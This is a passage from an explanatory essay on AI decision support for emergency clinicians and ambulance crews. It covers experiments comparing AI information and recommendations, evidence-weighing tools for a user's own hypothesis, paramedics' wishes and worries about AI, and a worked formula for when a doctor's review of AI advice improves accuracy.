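When AI gave people both information and recommendations, their odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, a significant improvement. Information alone didn't significantly improve the odds, but it wasn't significantly worse than information with recommendations. Neither kind of support made people slower.

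Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that combining information with recommendations improves decisions, but the recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement. They appeared when the report ended, and until then the screen was the same as the information screen. Yet answers that participants settled on before that point were also more accurate in the combined condition (64%) than with the information screen (55%). After a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times, which is too few to explain the gap between the conditions. The researchers also found no effect of whether the recommendation was right, although right advice should have helped more than wrong advice if people had improved by following it. Participants may have been more careful because they knew a recommendation was coming, or the early difference may be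 due to chance.

Wrong advice did little harm. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared before the participant had moved on. Participants answered 36 correctly and 34 incorrectly, and ran out of time on one. But they had already chosen 26 of the 34 wrong answers before they saw the advice, so it could have misled them at most eight times. The icing pilots suffered much more from wrong advice, but they didn't have a minute and a half to form their own view before seeing it.

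The drawback of that protection is that participants had already moved on in 134 of the 408 decisions before the recommendation appeared. An earlier recommendation would reach more people, but the AI would have less information to base it on, and it would be more likely to shape how they saw the patient. Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments with non-experts that are consistent with this concern. In one, people shown a wrong prediction at the start moved further away from it when they had more time. In the other, people who had already made a choice were more willing to change it to match the AI when they had more time. Under time pressure, people seem to stay close to whichever came first, the prediction or their own choice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, also found that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI.

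The trauma result fits poorly with the fireground hypothesis, which predicts a clear benefit from state information. But the estimate for information alone is imprecise and compatible with either a useful gain or a small loss. The content of the display also matters. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, warn that large amounts of raw data can add to responders' mental load if nothing helps them interpret it. They base this warning on earlier research and did not test it.

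### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed another kind of support in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The usual AI adviser gives an answer and then explains it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In Miller's proposal, the user names a hypothesis and the machine supplies the evidence for and against it, without giving a verdict. He built partly on a theory by Gary Klein and others about how people fit facts into an explanation and revise it. The naval display similarly listed evidence for and against a threat, but its designers had fixed the possible verdicts.

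One way to do this is to give each sign a weight:

weight of evidence = log₂ [P(sign if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(sign if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Each extra point doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true. In this invented example, a doctor asks about sepsis:

| Sign | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | Weight |
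|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 80% | 40% | +1 |
| Normal temperature | 30% | 60% | −1 |
| High lactate, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues | 60% | 15% | +2 |

The weights add up to +2, which multiplies the odds by four. If one in ten such patients has sepsis, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The doctor can see that nearly all of the increase depends on the lactate result and might repeat the test. The doctor can then ask about heart failure in the same way. Adding the weights is valid only if the signs are independent once the patient's condition is known, but signs of illness often occur together.

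Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a method based on these weights. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation, but they were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in another experiment, where people made little use of the evidence.

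Neither experiment tested clinicians in an emergency, and the trauma study doesn't provide that evidence either. Mastrianni and colleagues drafted a screen that separated the evidence for and against each treatment, but several of the doctors they consulted preferred one that highlighted abnormal values and changes. Weighing two lists takes time, and people in a hurry may skip them. The method also requires the user to name the right hypothesis, which the captain in the hot, quiet room could not have done.

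Miller still accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions that have to be made in very large numbers.

### What ambulance crews want

Ambulance crews have to work with less information than hospital teams. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical technicians and paramedics with 1 to 35 years of experience. Nineteen described how information from the caller degrades as it passes through the dispatcher to the crew. One had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest.

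The researchers asked the crews to imagine a completely accurate AI and say how they would use it. They then matched the suggestions to the stages of a call, relying partly on their own expertise:

| Stage | Help wanted |
|---|---|
| Dispatch and drive to the scene | Transcribing speech, recording when things happen, checking the crew's work |
| Arrival | Transcribing and recording |
| First contact with the patient | Transcribing, recording, following protocols |
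| Assessment, treatment and drive to the hospital | All of the above, plus answering medical questions, discussing the case, collecting and interpreting data, calculating doses, suggesting diagnoses |
| Leaving the scene | Transcribing, recording, following protocols, checking |
| At the hospital | Transcribing, recording, following protocols, checking, writing the report |
| Afterwards | Checking and writing the report |

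For many of these tasks, the crews wanted help with remembering, calculating and writing rather than with choosing a treatment. This work takes attention away from the patient. Checking a dose before giving it resembles the fire service's decision controls, because both test an action that the person has already chosen.

They were wary of an AI that would take over their judgement. Eleven worried about losing professional autonomy, and one paramedic said that without the thinking "we're just bodies that move other bodies around". Nineteen were concerned about accuracy and invented answers, and 15 feared extra work or distraction. One didn't want to be "talking to the patient while staring at my phone". Nine asked who would be liable if the AI was wrong. Others pointed out that a system could lose its connection in a rural area or misread a dark, noisy scene.

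These are opinions about imagined tools. A crew that would welcome a perfect dose calculator might reject one that was wrong 1% of the time. Hou and colleagues suggest that accuracy for medication doses should be above 99.9%.

They also compare the crews to the commanders in the fireground study, because both act without comparing options. The resemblance is only partial. The technician they quote on this point distrusted instinct and said, "we just go off of protocol." Recognising that a protocol applies takes experience, but the protocol itself is written down, so software can display it at the right moment. A prompt for the next step is therefore more useful to an ambulance crew than to a fire commander whose typical actions exist only in memory.

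### When the AI is usually right

All these experiments used weak or deliberately faulty advice. The sepsis model in the 2026 experiment found the 100 most similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. This can mislead because doctors give sicker patients stronger treatment, so a mild treatment can look effective when the patients who received it were just less ill. The results show how physicians handled this advice, but a better model could do much more.

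Greater accuracy does strengthen the case for recommendations. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, r the share of right ones that the doctor wrongly rejects, and c the share of wrong ones that the doctor corrects. The share of correct decisions is

q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × c

Suppose a doctor rejects 20% of an AI's right advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the doctor's review raises accuracy to 64%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, review lowers accuracy to 76%, so the doctor would do better to follow the AI every time. Review helps only when the AI's accuracy is below c ÷ (c + r), where c is the share of wrong advice the doctor corrects and r is the share of right advice the doctor rejects. Here that threshold is 67%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, review by a doctor who corrects 40% of its errors improves accuracy only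 if the doctor rejects less than about 2% of its right advice.

The AI's accuracy matters most in the cases where doctors would use it. Sivaraman and colleagues tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors know what to do in the easy cases, so an AI can perform very well on average and still add little where they want help.

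The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. A doctor who wrongly changes ten doses by a small amount and catches one fatal recommendation may have done more good than harm. A review could therefore concentrate on the few dangerous errors and leave the rest of the advice unchanged.

Much of what experienced clinicians add is information the AI doesn't have. Eleven of the 24 in the 2023 study said they would examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked. This advantage could shrink as hospitals feed more examination results and images into the software.

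Clinicians also learn by treating. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient needs more fluid may give a small amount and watch the blood pressure. "Response to treatment is diagnostic information," one clinician told the researchers. An AI's recommendation for the next four hours can include such a trial, and the AI can revise its advice once the result is in the record. But a doctor at the bedside can stop the fluid as soon as the patient's breathing gets worse.
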